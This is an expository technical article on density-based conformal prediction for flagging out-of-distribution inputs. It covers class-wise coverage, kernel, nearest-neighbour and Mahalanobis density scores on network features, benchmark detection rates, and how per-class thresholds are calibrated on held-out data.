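# Density-based conformal prediction for out-of-distribution detection: class-by-class thresholds, asymptotic coverage and the cost of many classes

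## Prediction sets, coverage and the empty answer

Density-based conformal prediction is a classification method that returns a set of labels for each input, whereas an ordinary classifier returns one label. For each class, the method estimates how densely that class's training examples fill the space of possible inputs. It includes the class's label in the set only if the new input lies where the class is dense enough, so the set can contain one label, several or none. Users read an empty set as a warning that the input may be an out-of-distribution input, or outlier, meaning one that comes from no class in the training data. *Cautious Deep Learning* (Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman, 2019) builds a classifier on this principle and applies it to image recognition with 1,000 classes.

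An input $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, its features, and each training example carries one of $K$ labels. The posterior $p(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the label is $y$, given $x$. The class-conditional density $p(x\mid y)$ describes how concentrated the inputs of class $y$ are around $x$. Adding up this density over a region gives the probability that an input of class $y$ lands there, but the density at a single point is not a probability.

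### Why some label always wins

Most classifiers estimate the posterior and output the label with the largest value. Bayes' rule connects it to the density:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid y)\,p(y)}{p(x)},\qquad p(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{K}p(x\mid j)\,p(j),$$

where $p(y)$ is the share of class $y$ among all inputs. At every point the $K$ posteriors add up to one, so the largest is never below $1/K$ and there is a winner however strange $x$ may be. The denominator $p(x)$, the overall density of inputs at $x$, is the term that measures strangeness. Far from all the data every $p(x\mid y)$ is tiny and so is $p(x)$, and the division scales the tiny numbers back up until they sum to one. Only their ratios remain.

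In a one-dimensional example, two equally common classes follow the normal distributions $N(0,1)$ and $N(4,1)$, which have means 0 and 4 and standard deviation 1. The input $x=12$ is eight standard deviations from the mean of the second class. The density of that class there is about $5\times10^{-15}$, and a draw from it lands that far out roughly once in $10^{15}$ tries. The density of the first class is only $e^{-40}$ times as large, so the posterior probability of the second class is about $1-e^{-40}$. The posterior is therefore practically 1 at a point that neither class would realistically produce.

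The problem gets worse further from the data. The logarithm of the odds in favour of the second class is $4x-8$, so the classifier is least confident at $x=2$, halfway between the classes, and its confidence approaches 1 as $x$ moves far away in either direction. Neural networks show much the same pattern. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) showed that networks built from ReLU units (which pass positive values on and turn negative ones into zero) almost always give high confidence far from their training data. The proofs in *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) use the reason for this, which is that scaling an input up far enough reduces the network to a single affine function (a linear function plus a constant) along that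 direction. The gaps between class scores then typically grow with distance, as $4x-8$ does. To prevent the resulting high confidence, the paper adds an extra class that dominates the original ones far from the data.

Low test error does not show that a classifier will handle points from a different distribution well. Guan and Tibshirani (2019), in *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems*, trained a logistic regression on two classes in the plane, and its error on held-out training data was extremely low. When they gave it points from a very different distribution, it assigned most of them to one class with high confidence.

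Hechtlinger and colleagues also object to the posterior's factor $p(y)$, which favors common classes. This makes sense when a classifier must choose one label, but a prediction set can hold any number of labels, so a rare class need not be left out because another class is more common. They argue that the decision on each label should therefore depend only on $p(x\mid y)$.

### Coverage, and the ranking behind it

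A classifier that may return any set needs a standard of correctness, or it could return all $K$ labels every time and never be wrong. The standard is coverage. Write $C(x)$ for the prediction set, the set of labels given to $x$, and $\alpha$ for the permitted miss rate, say 0.05. Marginal coverage requires

$$P\{Y\in C(X)\}\ge 1-\alpha$$

for a new input $X$ with true label $Y$, averaged over all classes together. Class-wise coverage requires the same for the inputs of each class separately: $P\{Y\in C(X)\mid Y=y\}\ge 1-\alpha$ for every $y$. Averaging over the classes turns class-wise coverage into marginal coverage, but the reverse step fails. Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, illustrate this with two overlapping normal classes of which the first makes up 95 percent of the inputs. In that setting a classifier that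 always answered with the first label would have 95 percent marginal coverage and would miss every member of the second class.

Sadinle and colleagues cite a result of Lei and Wasserman that rules out a stronger guarantee for continuous inputs, coverage of $1-\alpha$ at each individual point $x$. A method that achieved this for every possible distribution would have to return all $K$ labels.

Conformal prediction obtains its coverage by ranking scores. The method can use any score for how well an input fits a label. It computes this score for old examples whose labels are known and for the new input paired with each candidate label. If the candidate is the true label, the new pair is the same kind of example as the old ones, and its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, provided the scoring treats old and new examples alike. The true label therefore has at most an $\alpha$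 chance of ranking among the worst-fitting fraction $\alpha$. The method discards every candidate label whose score ranks that low and keeps the rest.

"Of a kind" means exchangeable. *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction* (Shafer and Vovk, 2007) starts from the definition that random variables are exchangeable if every ordering of their values is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. So are numbered tiles drawn from a bag without replacement, although each draw affects the next. The tutorial applies the ranking to 19 counts from an experiment of 1900 to predict the twentieth. It scores each number by its distance from the average of all twenty. Each of the twenty is equally likely to be the farthest from the average, so with probability at least 19/20 the new one is not. The whole numbers that would not be the farthest are 10 to 23, and the actual count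 was 16.

The ranking argument holds even when the score is bad. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) gives the extreme case of scores that are random noise. The prediction set is then a random sample of the labels, large enough to have the promised coverage but useless. The choice of score determines how informative the sets are and what an empty set means.

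### The rule and its three kinds of answer

The density-based method takes the estimated class-conditional density as its score:

$$C(x)=\{\,y:\hat p(x\mid y)\ge \hat t_y\,\}.$$

The hat marks an estimate. The threshold $\hat t_y$ is a density value chosen so that a share $1-\alpha$ of the examples of class $y$ have at least this density. The simplest exact version computes it from labelled examples that were not used to estimate the density. The acceptance region of label $y$ is the set of points whose estimated density for that class is at least $\hat t_y$. Such a set is called a level set of the estimated density.

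The true densities of the two normal classes are known, so their acceptance regions can be calculated directly. With $\alpha=0.05$, the threshold for each class is about 0.058, the height of the bell curve 1.96 standard deviations from its centre. The acceptance regions are $[-1.96,\,1.96]$ and $[2.04,\,5.96]$. With $\alpha=0.01$, the threshold drops to about 0.014 and the regions widen to $[-2.58,\,2.58]$ and $[1.42,\,6.58]$, which overlap.

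| Input $x$ | $p(x\mid 1)$ | $p(x\mid 2)$ | Posterior of class 2 | Set at $\alpha=0.05$ | Set at $\alpha=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.00013 | 0.0003 | {1} | {1} |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.054 | 0.5 | empty | {1, 2} |
| 5 | 0.0000015 | 0.24 | 0.999994 | {2} | {2} |
| 12 | $2\times10^{-32}$ | $5\times10^{-15}$ | $1-e^{-40}$ | empty | empty |

The inputs 5 and 12 have nearly the same posterior, but the densities distinguish them. A set with two labels, as at $x=2$ with $\alpha=0.01$, means the input looks like an ordinary member of both classes, while the empty set at $x=12$ means the input looks like a member of neither. Hechtlinger and colleagues describe these as two kinds of uncertainty, ambiguity among the given classes and outlyingness relative to all of them, and a single posterior value cannot tell them apart.

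The row for $x=2$ shows, however, that an empty set does not always indicate an outlier. With $\alpha=0.05$ the input falls into the narrow gap between the two regions and gets no label, though it is only two standard deviations from either centre. Of all inputs from the first class, 95 percent get their true label. About 2.9 percent get the empty set, most of them in the left tail and a few in the gap. The remaining 2.1 percent fall in the other class's region and get only the wrong label. The 2.9 percent is the false alarm rate, the share of ordinary inputs that receive the empty set. It can never exceed the miss rate, because an empty set always omits the true label. A smaller $\alpha$ closes the gap and reduces the false alarms, but produces more sets with two labels. Lowering $\alpha$ has little effect on $x=12$, which stays outside both regions until $\alpha$ falls to around $10^{-15}$.

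### How the empty set became an answer

Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman, Craig Saunders and Vladimir Vapnik developed conformal prediction between 1996 and 1999, according to the history that Angelopoulos and Bates give. Empty prediction sets were a known by-product. Shafer and Vovk work through a case with 24 iris flowers of two species and a 25th whose sepal, at 6.8 cm, is the longest in the sample. They score a flower by its distance to the nearest flower of the same species relative to the nearest of the other. A label's conformal p-value is the fraction of flowers that fit no better than the new one does under that label. It is 0.08 for *setosa* and 0.32 for *versicolor*. A permitted miss rate of one third excludes both labels, so the set is empty. Shafer and Vovk call this a prediction known to be false, and also a signal that the flower is unusual for either species. The flower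 was a *versicolor*. They advise reporting the smallest miss rate at which the set is empty, here 0.32, as the "credibility" of the prediction.

The idea of flagging outliers with conformal prediction is therefore older than the density-based classifier. Gammerman and Vovk (2008), in *Hedging Predictions in Machine Learning*, say that credibility will be very low if the training images show digits and the new image shows a letter. But a hard digit can also have low credibility. Their table of results for handwritten digits contains a genuine 6 for which no label has a p-value above 1.43 percent, so it would have received the empty set at $\alpha=0.05$. Early work also did not treat the empty set as a goal. In a trial with 1,000 random samples of irises, Shafer and Vovk counted up to 49 empty sets, depending on the score, and judged them as uninformative in practice as the sets that contained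 both species.

Lei, Robins and Wasserman (2011) used density to build prediction regions for unlabeled data in *Efficient Nonparametric Conformal Prediction Regions*, a preprint of work published in a journal in 2013. They sought the smallest region that contains a future observation with probability $1-\alpha$. Under mild conditions this region is a level set of the true density, so an estimated density is the natural score to rank. They named quality control and anomaly detection among the uses, since an item outside the region deserves a closer look. The class-by-class rule applies the same construction $K$ times, once to the inputs of each class.

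For labelled data, Lei (2014), in *Classification with confidence*, first built two regions, one per class, each with its own coverage level, and treated their overlap as an ambiguous zone that needs further investigation. Lei required the two regions together to fill the whole space, so every input received at least one label. Sadinle and colleagues extended the idea to $K$ classes and found the sets with the smallest average size for a given coverage. These sets contain the labels with $p(y\mid x)\ge t_y$, where $t_y$ is a threshold on the posterior. They can be empty too, when the classes are well separated or the permitted miss rate is high. Sadinle and colleagues regarded that as a defect and offered two repairs. The first replaces each empty set with the label from an ordinary classifier. The second lowers the thresholds step by step until they sum to at most one, which ensures that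 every point meets at least one of them.

Their wish to fill the empty region is reasonable, because both labels are plausible there and a set ought to contain both. For the two normal classes with $\alpha=0.05$ in each, the posterior rule accepts the first label everywhere below 1.64 and the second everywhere above 2.36, which leaves the stretch in between empty. It gives the second label to $x=12$ and to every larger number. As Hechtlinger and colleagues object, an empty set under this rule tends to mark the points where the classes are most evenly matched, and it does not indicate distance from the data.

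Still, the posterior rule does better on the ordinary inputs it was designed for. In the same example, it gives the wrong label to 0.9 percent of them, against 2.1 percent for the density rule, because all the misses it is allowed fall on the side facing the other class. Half of the density rule's allowed misses fall in the outer tail, because it also has an outer boundary.

A recent case suggests that the difference matters outside toy examples, though less starkly than in the $x=12$ example. *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (2026) describes a classifier of astronomical spectra whose prediction sets are based on the network's estimated posteriors. At $\alpha=0.10$, 77.5 percent of the spectra from unfamiliar classes received exactly one label, which was necessarily wrong. At $\alpha=0.20$, 40 percent of them received the empty set. A posterior score can therefore flag real outliers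 when the network gives no class a high posterior, but here it did so at a setting that allows prediction sets to omit the true label for a fifth of ordinary spectra.

Earlier researchers tried to avoid empty sets, but Hechtlinger and colleagues wrote, "we use this as a feature". Later work such as *Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations* (2025) interprets the empty set in the same way. An input that scores low for every class may be an outlier, so the algorithm abstains.

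The opening illustration again uses irises, now with three species and only two measurements, sepal length and petal length, so the whole input space can be plotted. It shows the decision regions of three methods. A support vector machine, which separates classes by a boundary with a wide margin, assigns almost the entire plane to one species. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which uses the labels of the closest training flowers, divides the plane into two half-planes with an infinite strip between them. Both draw sensible boundaries near the flowers, but elsewhere they predict different species, each with a probability near one, and a small change in a few flowers could move their boundaries a long way. The density-based prediction sets, with $\alpha=0.05$, contain labels only near the flowers, including two labels where regions overlap, and are empty over the rest of the plane. Each density-based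 region depends only on the flowers of its own species, so adding a fourth species would not change the other three regions.

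## Estimating a density for each class

For each class $y$, a density estimator uses the feature vectors of the class's $n_y$ training examples to compute a score $\hat p(x\mid y)$ for any point $x$, including points far from every example.

The scores do not have to be accurate densities, because the threshold for each class is itself the score of an example from that class. Applying an increasing function, such as the logarithm, to every score in a class transforms the threshold in the same way, so the acceptance region does not change. Hechtlinger and colleagues therefore ask only for "ordering consistency", meaning that where the true density of a class is clearly higher at one point than at another, the estimate should be higher there too. They offer this as an intuitive reason why the method can work with thousands of features, where accurate density estimation is very hard, and leave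 the theory to future work.

### Three ways to score a point

A kernel density estimate places a small bump on each training example and averages the bumps:

$$\hat p(x\mid y)=\frac{1}{n_y h^d}\sum_{i=1}^{n_y}\kappa\!\left(\frac{x-x_i}{h}\right).$$

Here $x_1,\dots,x_{n_y}$ are the examples of class $y$, and $\kappa$ is the shape of the bump, usually the standard normal density. The bandwidth $h$ sets the bump's width. The estimate assumes only that the true density changes little over distances of about $h$. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of outlier detectors for reinforcement learning, includes this method because it is flexible, but warns that it becomes computationally demanding with many features.

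Suppose a class has one feature and three examples, at 1, 2 and 4, and the bandwidth is 1. The point $x=3$ lies at distances 2, 1 and 1 from the examples. The heights of the normal curve at those distances are 0.054, 0.242 and 0.242, which add up to 0.538. Dividing by $n_y h=3$ gives a density of 0.18. The same calculation at $x=4.5$ gives 0.12, so $x=3$, in the gap between two examples, ranks above $x=4.5$, just outside the examples.

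With a bandwidth of 0.25 the order reverses. The density at 3 drops to 0.00036, because the narrow bumps hardly reach into the gap, while the density at 4.5 is 0.072. Only the order of the scores matters, but the bandwidth can change that order and therefore which points a class accepts. A common default is Scott's rule, which *MOOD* (2026) uses in a benchmark of outlier detectors for materials science. It sets the bandwidth to the spread of the data times $n_y^{-1/(d+4)}$. For 1,200 examples this factor is 0.24 with one feature and 0.997 with 2,048 features, which makes each bump about as wide as the whole class.

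The nearest-neighbour estimate fixes a number of examples and lets the width vary. Write $r_k(x)$ for the distance from $x$ to the $k$-th nearest example of class $y$. A ball of that radius around $x$ contains $k$ of the $n_y$ examples, so dividing this share by the volume of the ball gives a density:

$$\hat p(x\mid y)=\frac{k}{n_y\,V_d\,r_k(x)^d},$$

where $V_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius one in $d$ dimensions. The assumption is that the density is roughly constant inside the ball. Within one class only $r_k(x)$ varies, so a program can rank points by this distance and skip the rest of the formula. This also avoids unmanageable numbers. With 2,048 features, making the distance 1 percent longer divides the density by about 700 million, but the ranking is the same either way. Hechtlinger and colleagues report that the neighbour distance is faster in practice than the kernel estimate.

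Comparing densities between classes takes more care, because a fixed $k$ is a larger share of a small class than of a large one. *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* (2026) uses class densities to choose which test inputs people should check first. To make these densities comparable between classes, it sets $k$ in proportion to the class size $n_y$.

A Gaussian estimate summarises the class by its mean $\mu_y$ and its covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which holds the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair. Its log density is

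$$\log\hat p(x\mid y)=-\tfrac12\,(x-\mu_y)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu_y)-\tfrac12\log\det\Sigma-\tfrac d2\log 2\pi .$$

The product $(x-\mu_y)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu_y)$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance from the class mean relative to the data's spread in each direction. The remaining terms do not depend on $x$, so ranking points by log density gives the same order as ranking them by closeness to the mean under this distance. This estimate makes the strongest assumption, that the class forms a single elliptical cloud.

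The three methods give these results for the examples at 1, 2 and 4:

| Point $x$ | Kernel, $h=1$ | Kernel, $h=0.25$ | Distance to 2nd neighbour | Gaussian density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 1 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 0.00036 | 1 | 0.28 |
| 4.5 | 0.12 | 0.072 | 2.5 | 0.071 |
| 7 | 0.0015 | $3\times10^{-32}$ | 5 | 0.00029 |

All of the estimates give 7 the lowest density, but they differ in the gap. The Gaussian peaks at the mean, 2.33, so it scores 3 almost as high as 2, and it would do so even if the class consisted of two separate clusters.

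The Gaussian also needs a covariance matrix that has an inverse. The matrix estimated from a class has none whenever the class doesn't have more examples than features. With 2,048 features, the matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and a class of 1,200 examples is too small to give an invertible one. *MMDCP* (Lin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) solves the problem by keeping only the variances and setting every covariance to zero. It uses the resulting distance as the score in a conformal method that also treats an example with an empty prediction set as an outlier.

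This simplification makes the score insensitive to unusual combinations of feature values. Take two features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9. The simplified squared distance is 8 for both $(2,2)$ and $(2,-2)$. The full squared Mahalanobis distance is 4.2 for $(2,2)$, where both features are high together as expected from their correlation, and 80 for $(2,-2)$.

Many detectors instead estimate one covariance matrix for all classes together, after subtracting from each example the mean of its class. Pooling provides enough examples, but it assumes that all classes have the same shape and differ only in position. Some implementations also add a tiny constant to the diagonal to guarantee that the matrix can be inverted. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026), for example, adds $10^{-5}$.

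### Features from a trained network

Estimating densities directly from pixel values works badly for images. In *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025) trained a diffusion model, a generative network that can be used to compute densities, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The model gave higher densities to photographs of house numbers, from the SVHN collection, than to CIFAR-10 images. Ding and colleagues attribute this to backgrounds, colours and textures, which dominate pixel distances between images. Moving an object slightly to one side changes many pixels, while two unrelated pictures with similar colours can have similar pixel values.

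The usual remedy is to remove the last layer of a network already trained to classify images and use the inputs to that layer as features. Training brings the features of images in the same class close together. When Ding and colleagues fitted their diffusion model to such features, taken from a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the density separated the house numbers from the ordinary images far better.

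Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show that density is the best possible outlier score if the outliers are spread uniformly. But a network stretches some parts of the input space and compresses others, so outliers that are uniform in pixels are generally not uniform in features. For the same reason, a point with low density in one space can have high density in the other. We therefore cannot use this result to choose the features.

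The choice of network can matter much more than the choice of estimator. Ding and colleagues compared three networks trained on images without labels, using ImageNet photographs as ordinary inputs and four other collections as outliers. Detection rates here are the share of outliers rejected when the cutoff wrongly rejects 5 percent of ordinary inputs; the papers usually report the share of outliers accepted. The diffusion density detected 20 percent of outliers with features from MAE, 43 percent with DINO and 68 percent with DINOv2. The distance to the nearest neighbours detected 23, 42 and 70 percent. MAE and DINO share an architecture, a training collection and a feature count of 768, so the gap between their results comes from how they were trained.

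Using a network also creates a failure that no density estimate can fix. If the network maps two inputs to the same features, each class density has the same value at both, and they receive the same prediction set. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) describes this happening to an ordinary input and an outlier, which is called feature collapse. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) tests for it by comparing the densities of ordinary inputs with those of a set of outliers. If the two do not overlap at all, those outliers have not collapsed onto ordinary features. The test needs examples of the outliers, which a user often does not have.

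In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A network can tell cats from vehicles without the features that distinguish cats from dogs, and the dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats'. A Mahalanobis score ranked a random in-distribution image above a random dog only 53.7 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

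They also found limits with larger networks. For four networks trained on ImageNet, they fitted a linear classifier to the features of ordinary images and outliers, giving it information no real detector has. The classifier still could not separate the harder outlier collections cleanly. A nonlinear classifier might do somewhat better, so this result does not strictly bound what the features allow. Restricting the Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions in feature space improved its ranking by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best directions for one collection of outliers worsened detection of others.

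Collapse can also hide inputs that look nothing like the training data. In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) studied networks trained on a single kind of image, such as microscope images of colon tissue. They prove that idealised training, which keeps no unnecessary information, discards whatever all these images have in common, because shared features don't help tell the classes apart. Real networks only approximate this ideal.

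Their measurements nevertheless support the same conclusion. With features from a network fine-tuned on colon tissue, a Mahalanobis detector caught 72 percent of handwritten digits and a nearest-neighbour detector 73 percent. Using general-purpose DINOv2 features instead caught practically all of them. But the fine-tuned features were better for tissue types absent from the training data, detecting 59 and 60 percent against 33 percent. Yang and colleagues therefore screen inputs with the general features first, then apply a detector using the fine-tuned features to those that pass. With nearest neighbours in both stages, this caught 99.7 percent of the digits and 58.5 percent of the unseen tissue types.

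### One thousand densities on ImageNet

Hechtlinger and colleagues built their largest example on ImageNet, which has more than 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. They removed the last layer of Xception, a convolutional network already trained on these classes, leaving 2,048 features per image. They fitted a separate kernel density estimate to the training images of each class, using "default bandwidth levels" to avoid overfitting, but do not give the values. For a normal kernel with a bandwidth of 1, the constant in front of the sum is about $10^{-817}$, which is too small for a computer's ordinary number format, so in practice the scores have to be computed as logarithms.

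As a sanity check, they used the densities as an ordinary classifier, assigning each validation image to the class with the highest density. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which this is the true class, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the true class is among the five with the highest densities.

| Classifier | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 separate densities on Xception features | 0.721 | 0.863 |
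| Xception itself | 0.79 | 0.945 |
| GoogLeNet, the 2014 competition winner | 0.687 | 0.889 |

The result pleasantly surprised them, and it is good for densities that are each estimated from only one of the 1,000 classes. Evidently the kernel estimates keep most of the information about which class an image resembles most. But the densities are not entirely independent of the other classes, because Xception learned its features from the labels of all 1,000 and so had already separated the classes before anyone estimated a density. This also limits the benefit of adding a class without changing the others, since the existing features may not distinguish the new class from the old ones.

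The check does not test outlier detection, partly because all the validation images belong to the 1,000 classes. It also compares the densities of different classes at the same image, whereas the prediction set depends on comparing the same density at different images. Multiplying all 1,000 densities at each image by an arbitrary positive number that depends on the image would not change which class has the highest density, so both accuracies would stay the same, but it could completely change the order of images within each class. Dividing by the overall density $p(x)$, which turns the densities of equally common classes into posteriors, is one example.

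### Gaussian and nearest-neighbour detectors

In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Lee et al. (2018) fitted a Gaussian to the network features of each class, with one shared covariance matrix, and scored an input by its Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. Because the covariance is shared, the nearest class also has the highest density. A single cutoff on this distance applies to all classes. An input beyond the cutoff corresponds to an empty prediction set, but the detector does not aim for a given coverage in each class.

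Lee and colleagues base their argument for the Gaussian on the last layer of the network, which computes posteriors whose log odds are linear in the features. Gaussian classes with a shared covariance produce posteriors of the same form, because the term $x^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x$ cancels in the difference between two class log densities, leaving only linear terms and constants. Lee and colleagues conclude that the features "might" be Gaussian, but many other distributions lead to the same posteriors. The canceled term also grows fastest far from the data, so the form of the posterior gives very little information about the region where outliers lie.

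They did find that choosing the nearest class mean was about as accurate as the network's own classification on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. This is the same kind of check as the ImageNet one, but here there are also results on outliers. With CIFAR-10 as ordinary data and SVHN, a set of house-number images, as outliers, the plain Mahalanobis score detected 54.5 percent of outliers at a false alarm rate of 5 percent, compared with 32.5 percent for the largest posterior. A density can therefore classify about as accurately as the network and still miss almost half of the outliers.

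Adding two steps to the estimate of one density per class on the final features raised the detection rate to 96.4 percent. The first step changes each input slightly to increase its score before measuring it, which tends to widen the gap between ordinary inputs and outliers. The second combines the distances from several layers of the network, with weights learned by logistic regression on validation data.

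Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, questioned the Gaussian assumption. A statistical test rejected normality for the features of every class they examined. They instead scaled every feature vector to length one and scored an input by its distance to the $k$-th nearest training example. Their detector pools the examples of all classes, so it estimates the overall density $p(x)$ rather than $p(x\mid y)$. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50 network, it detected 45 percent of outliers, against 13 percent for the Mahalanobis distance. The scaling was essential because ordinary images tended to have longer feature vectors than outliers, so without it they could be farther from one another than from the outliers.

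On CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour method detected more outliers on average than the Mahalanobis distance (71 percent against 62), but fewer when the outliers came from SVHN (72 percent against 91).

Later work showed that much of the Mahalanobis distance's error came from the length of the feature vectors. If a class's features were Gaussian in about 1,000 dimensions, their lengths would hardly vary, but Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that the lengths vary widely in several strong networks, both between and within classes. In those networks, inputs with short feature vectors are close to the class means whatever the image shows. Black or single-colour images often produce short vectors, which explains why the detector accepted some of them.

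They correct this by scaling every feature vector to length one before computing the means and the shared covariance. In SwinV2-B, a transformer, this reduced a measure of how much the variances of individual classes deviate from the shared one from 0.26 to 0.12. They also ran 17 tests with artificial noise images, counting a test as failed if the detector accepted at least 10 percent of the images. Without scaling, the detector failed between 5 and 14 tests on three networks, and with scaling it failed none.

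Across 44 ImageNet networks, scaling raised the average detection rate from 57.5 to 65.1 percent. Three networks did slightly worse with scaling. Two of them came from a training recipe that already produces feature lengths close to those expected under a Gaussian, so there was little to correct.

*MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) combines the scaled distance with the variance of an image's distances to the class means. An ordinary image tends to be close to one class mean and about equally far from all the others, which makes the variance high. An outlier is more often far from all of them. An image therefore scores as more ordinary when it is close to the nearest class mean and its distances have a high variance. The variance alone has a detection rate of only 11 percent, but adding it to the distance improves detection. The gain is smallest for a network with 768 features and 1,000 classes.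 The theory assumes that all the class means are equally far from one another, which is impossible for 1,000 means in 768 dimensions.

These are the average detection rates on ImageNet, in percent, at a false alarm rate of 5 percent:

| Study | Networks | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, scaled features | With variance added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | 1 | 45.3 | 12.6 | – | – |
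| Müller and Hein | 44 | 51.1 | 57.5 | 65.1 | – |
| Kim and Yoon | 3 | 36.9 | 37.1 | 52.6 | 55.3 |

The rows are not directly comparable, because Sun and colleagues used different outlier collections and each study used different networks. Still, neither nearest neighbours nor the plain Mahalanobis distance is consistently better. Their order can reverse even for the same architecture. Müller and Hein tested a ResNet-50 from a different training run and found the Mahalanobis distance ahead, by 50.5 to 32.2 percent. Only scaling the features helps consistently. The averages also hide large differences between kinds of outliers. Kim and Yoon's detector caught 84 percent of images from iNaturalist, a collection of nature photographs, but 24 percent of those in SSB-Hard, whose categories are close to ImageNet's.

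Some recent work replaces the Gaussian with a more flexible density. *ConjNorm* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2024) chooses from a wider family of distributions by searching for the norm, the measure of vector length, that best suits the data. They report detection rates up to 28 percentage points higher than the previous best method on ImageNet. Ding and colleagues also built a class-conditional version of their diffusion density, in which one model covers all the classes and takes the class as an extra input. To avoid computing 1,000 densities, the detector evaluates only the density for the class that the original classifier predicts. This did better than most of the detectors they compared it with. As it stands, it cannot produce the prediction sets of Hechtlinger and colleagues, which need a score for every label.

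Nearly all of these detectors apply one cutoff to every class, and false alarms are more common in some classes than in others. When Müller and Hein set the cutoff for SwinV2-B to reject 5 percent of ordinary images, the rejected images came from only 634 of the 1,000 classes. Scaling the features spread the rejections more evenly, across 728 classes, but the other 272 still had none.

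## Setting each class's threshold on held-out data

Each class now has a density estimate, and the remaining task is to choose the density value below which the class refuses an input. The examples behind the estimate are a poor guide, because a kernel estimate puts a bump on each of them and so tends to score them higher than new examples of the same class. Hechtlinger and colleagues give a version of their method that sets the thresholds on separate examples, which is what makes an exact guarantee possible. Training handles one class at a time:

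1. Split the examples of class $y$ at random into two parts.
2. Fit the density estimate $\hat p(x\mid y)$ to the first part.
3. Compute this density at every example in the second part, the calibration set.
4. Take a low quantile of these scores as the threshold $\hat t_y$.

Prediction then compares the new input's density under each class with that class's threshold.

The earlier kernel estimate had bandwidth 1 and was built from examples at 1, 2 and 4. If the calibration set holds nine more examples of the class, at 0.5, 1.2, 1.5, 2, 2.4, 3, 3.3, 4.5 and 5.2, their two lowest scores are 0.066, at 5.2, and 0.12, at 4.5. With $\alpha=0.2$ the threshold is the second-lowest score, 0.12. A new input at 0.3 has density 0.14 and is accepted into the class, while one at 5 has density 0.08 and is rejected.

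Hechtlinger and colleagues call the threshold the "$1-\alpha$ quantile" of the scores, which is easy to misread. The 0.95 quantile usually means the value that 95 percent of the scores do not exceed, and a threshold there would refuse about 95 percent of the class. Their formula, for $n$ scores, is

$$\hat t_y=\sup\Big\{t:\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} I\big(\hat p(X_i\mid y)\ge t\big)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha\Big\},$$

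where $I$ is 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. This is the largest value that a share of at least $1-\alpha$ of the scores reach or exceed. In the usual terminology it is the lower $\alpha$ quantile, and their pseudocode does pass $\alpha$ to the quantile function.

### Why ranking guarantees coverage

Let $n$ be the number of calibration examples of class $y$, and sort their scores from lowest to highest as $s_{(1)},\dots,s_{(n)}$. The exact version of the method uses the threshold $s_{(k)}$ with

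$$k=\lfloor \alpha(n+1)\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. Let $s$ be the score of a new input that also comes from class $y$.

Hold the first part of the data fixed, so that the density estimate is a fixed function. The $n$ calibration examples and the new input all come from class $y$, and none of them influenced this function. They are exchangeable, and so are their $n+1$ scores. If no two scores are equal, the new score is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 (the lowest) to $n+1$. It lies below $s_{(k)}$ exactly when fewer than $k$ calibration scores lie below it, which means that its rank is at most $k$. Hence

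$$P\{Y\notin C(X)\mid Y=y\}=\frac{k}{n+1}\le\alpha .$$

This is class-wise coverage, and it holds for any $n$. Marginal coverage follows by averaging over the classes.

The number of calibration examples in a class is usually random too. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) show in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that the argument still holds, because the examples with label $y$ remain exchangeable once we know which ones they are.

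Rounding down can make coverage higher than necessary, but by less than $1/(n+1)$. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) state in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* that, without ties, class-wise coverage lies between $1-\alpha$ and $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$.

Tied scores can only raise coverage, because an input whose score equals the threshold gets the label, but they can make the method useless. Suppose a program computes densities directly instead of their logarithms, and at least $k$ calibration scores are so small that its number format rounds them to zero. The threshold is then zero and every input gets that class's label, so coverage is perfect but no input gets the empty set.

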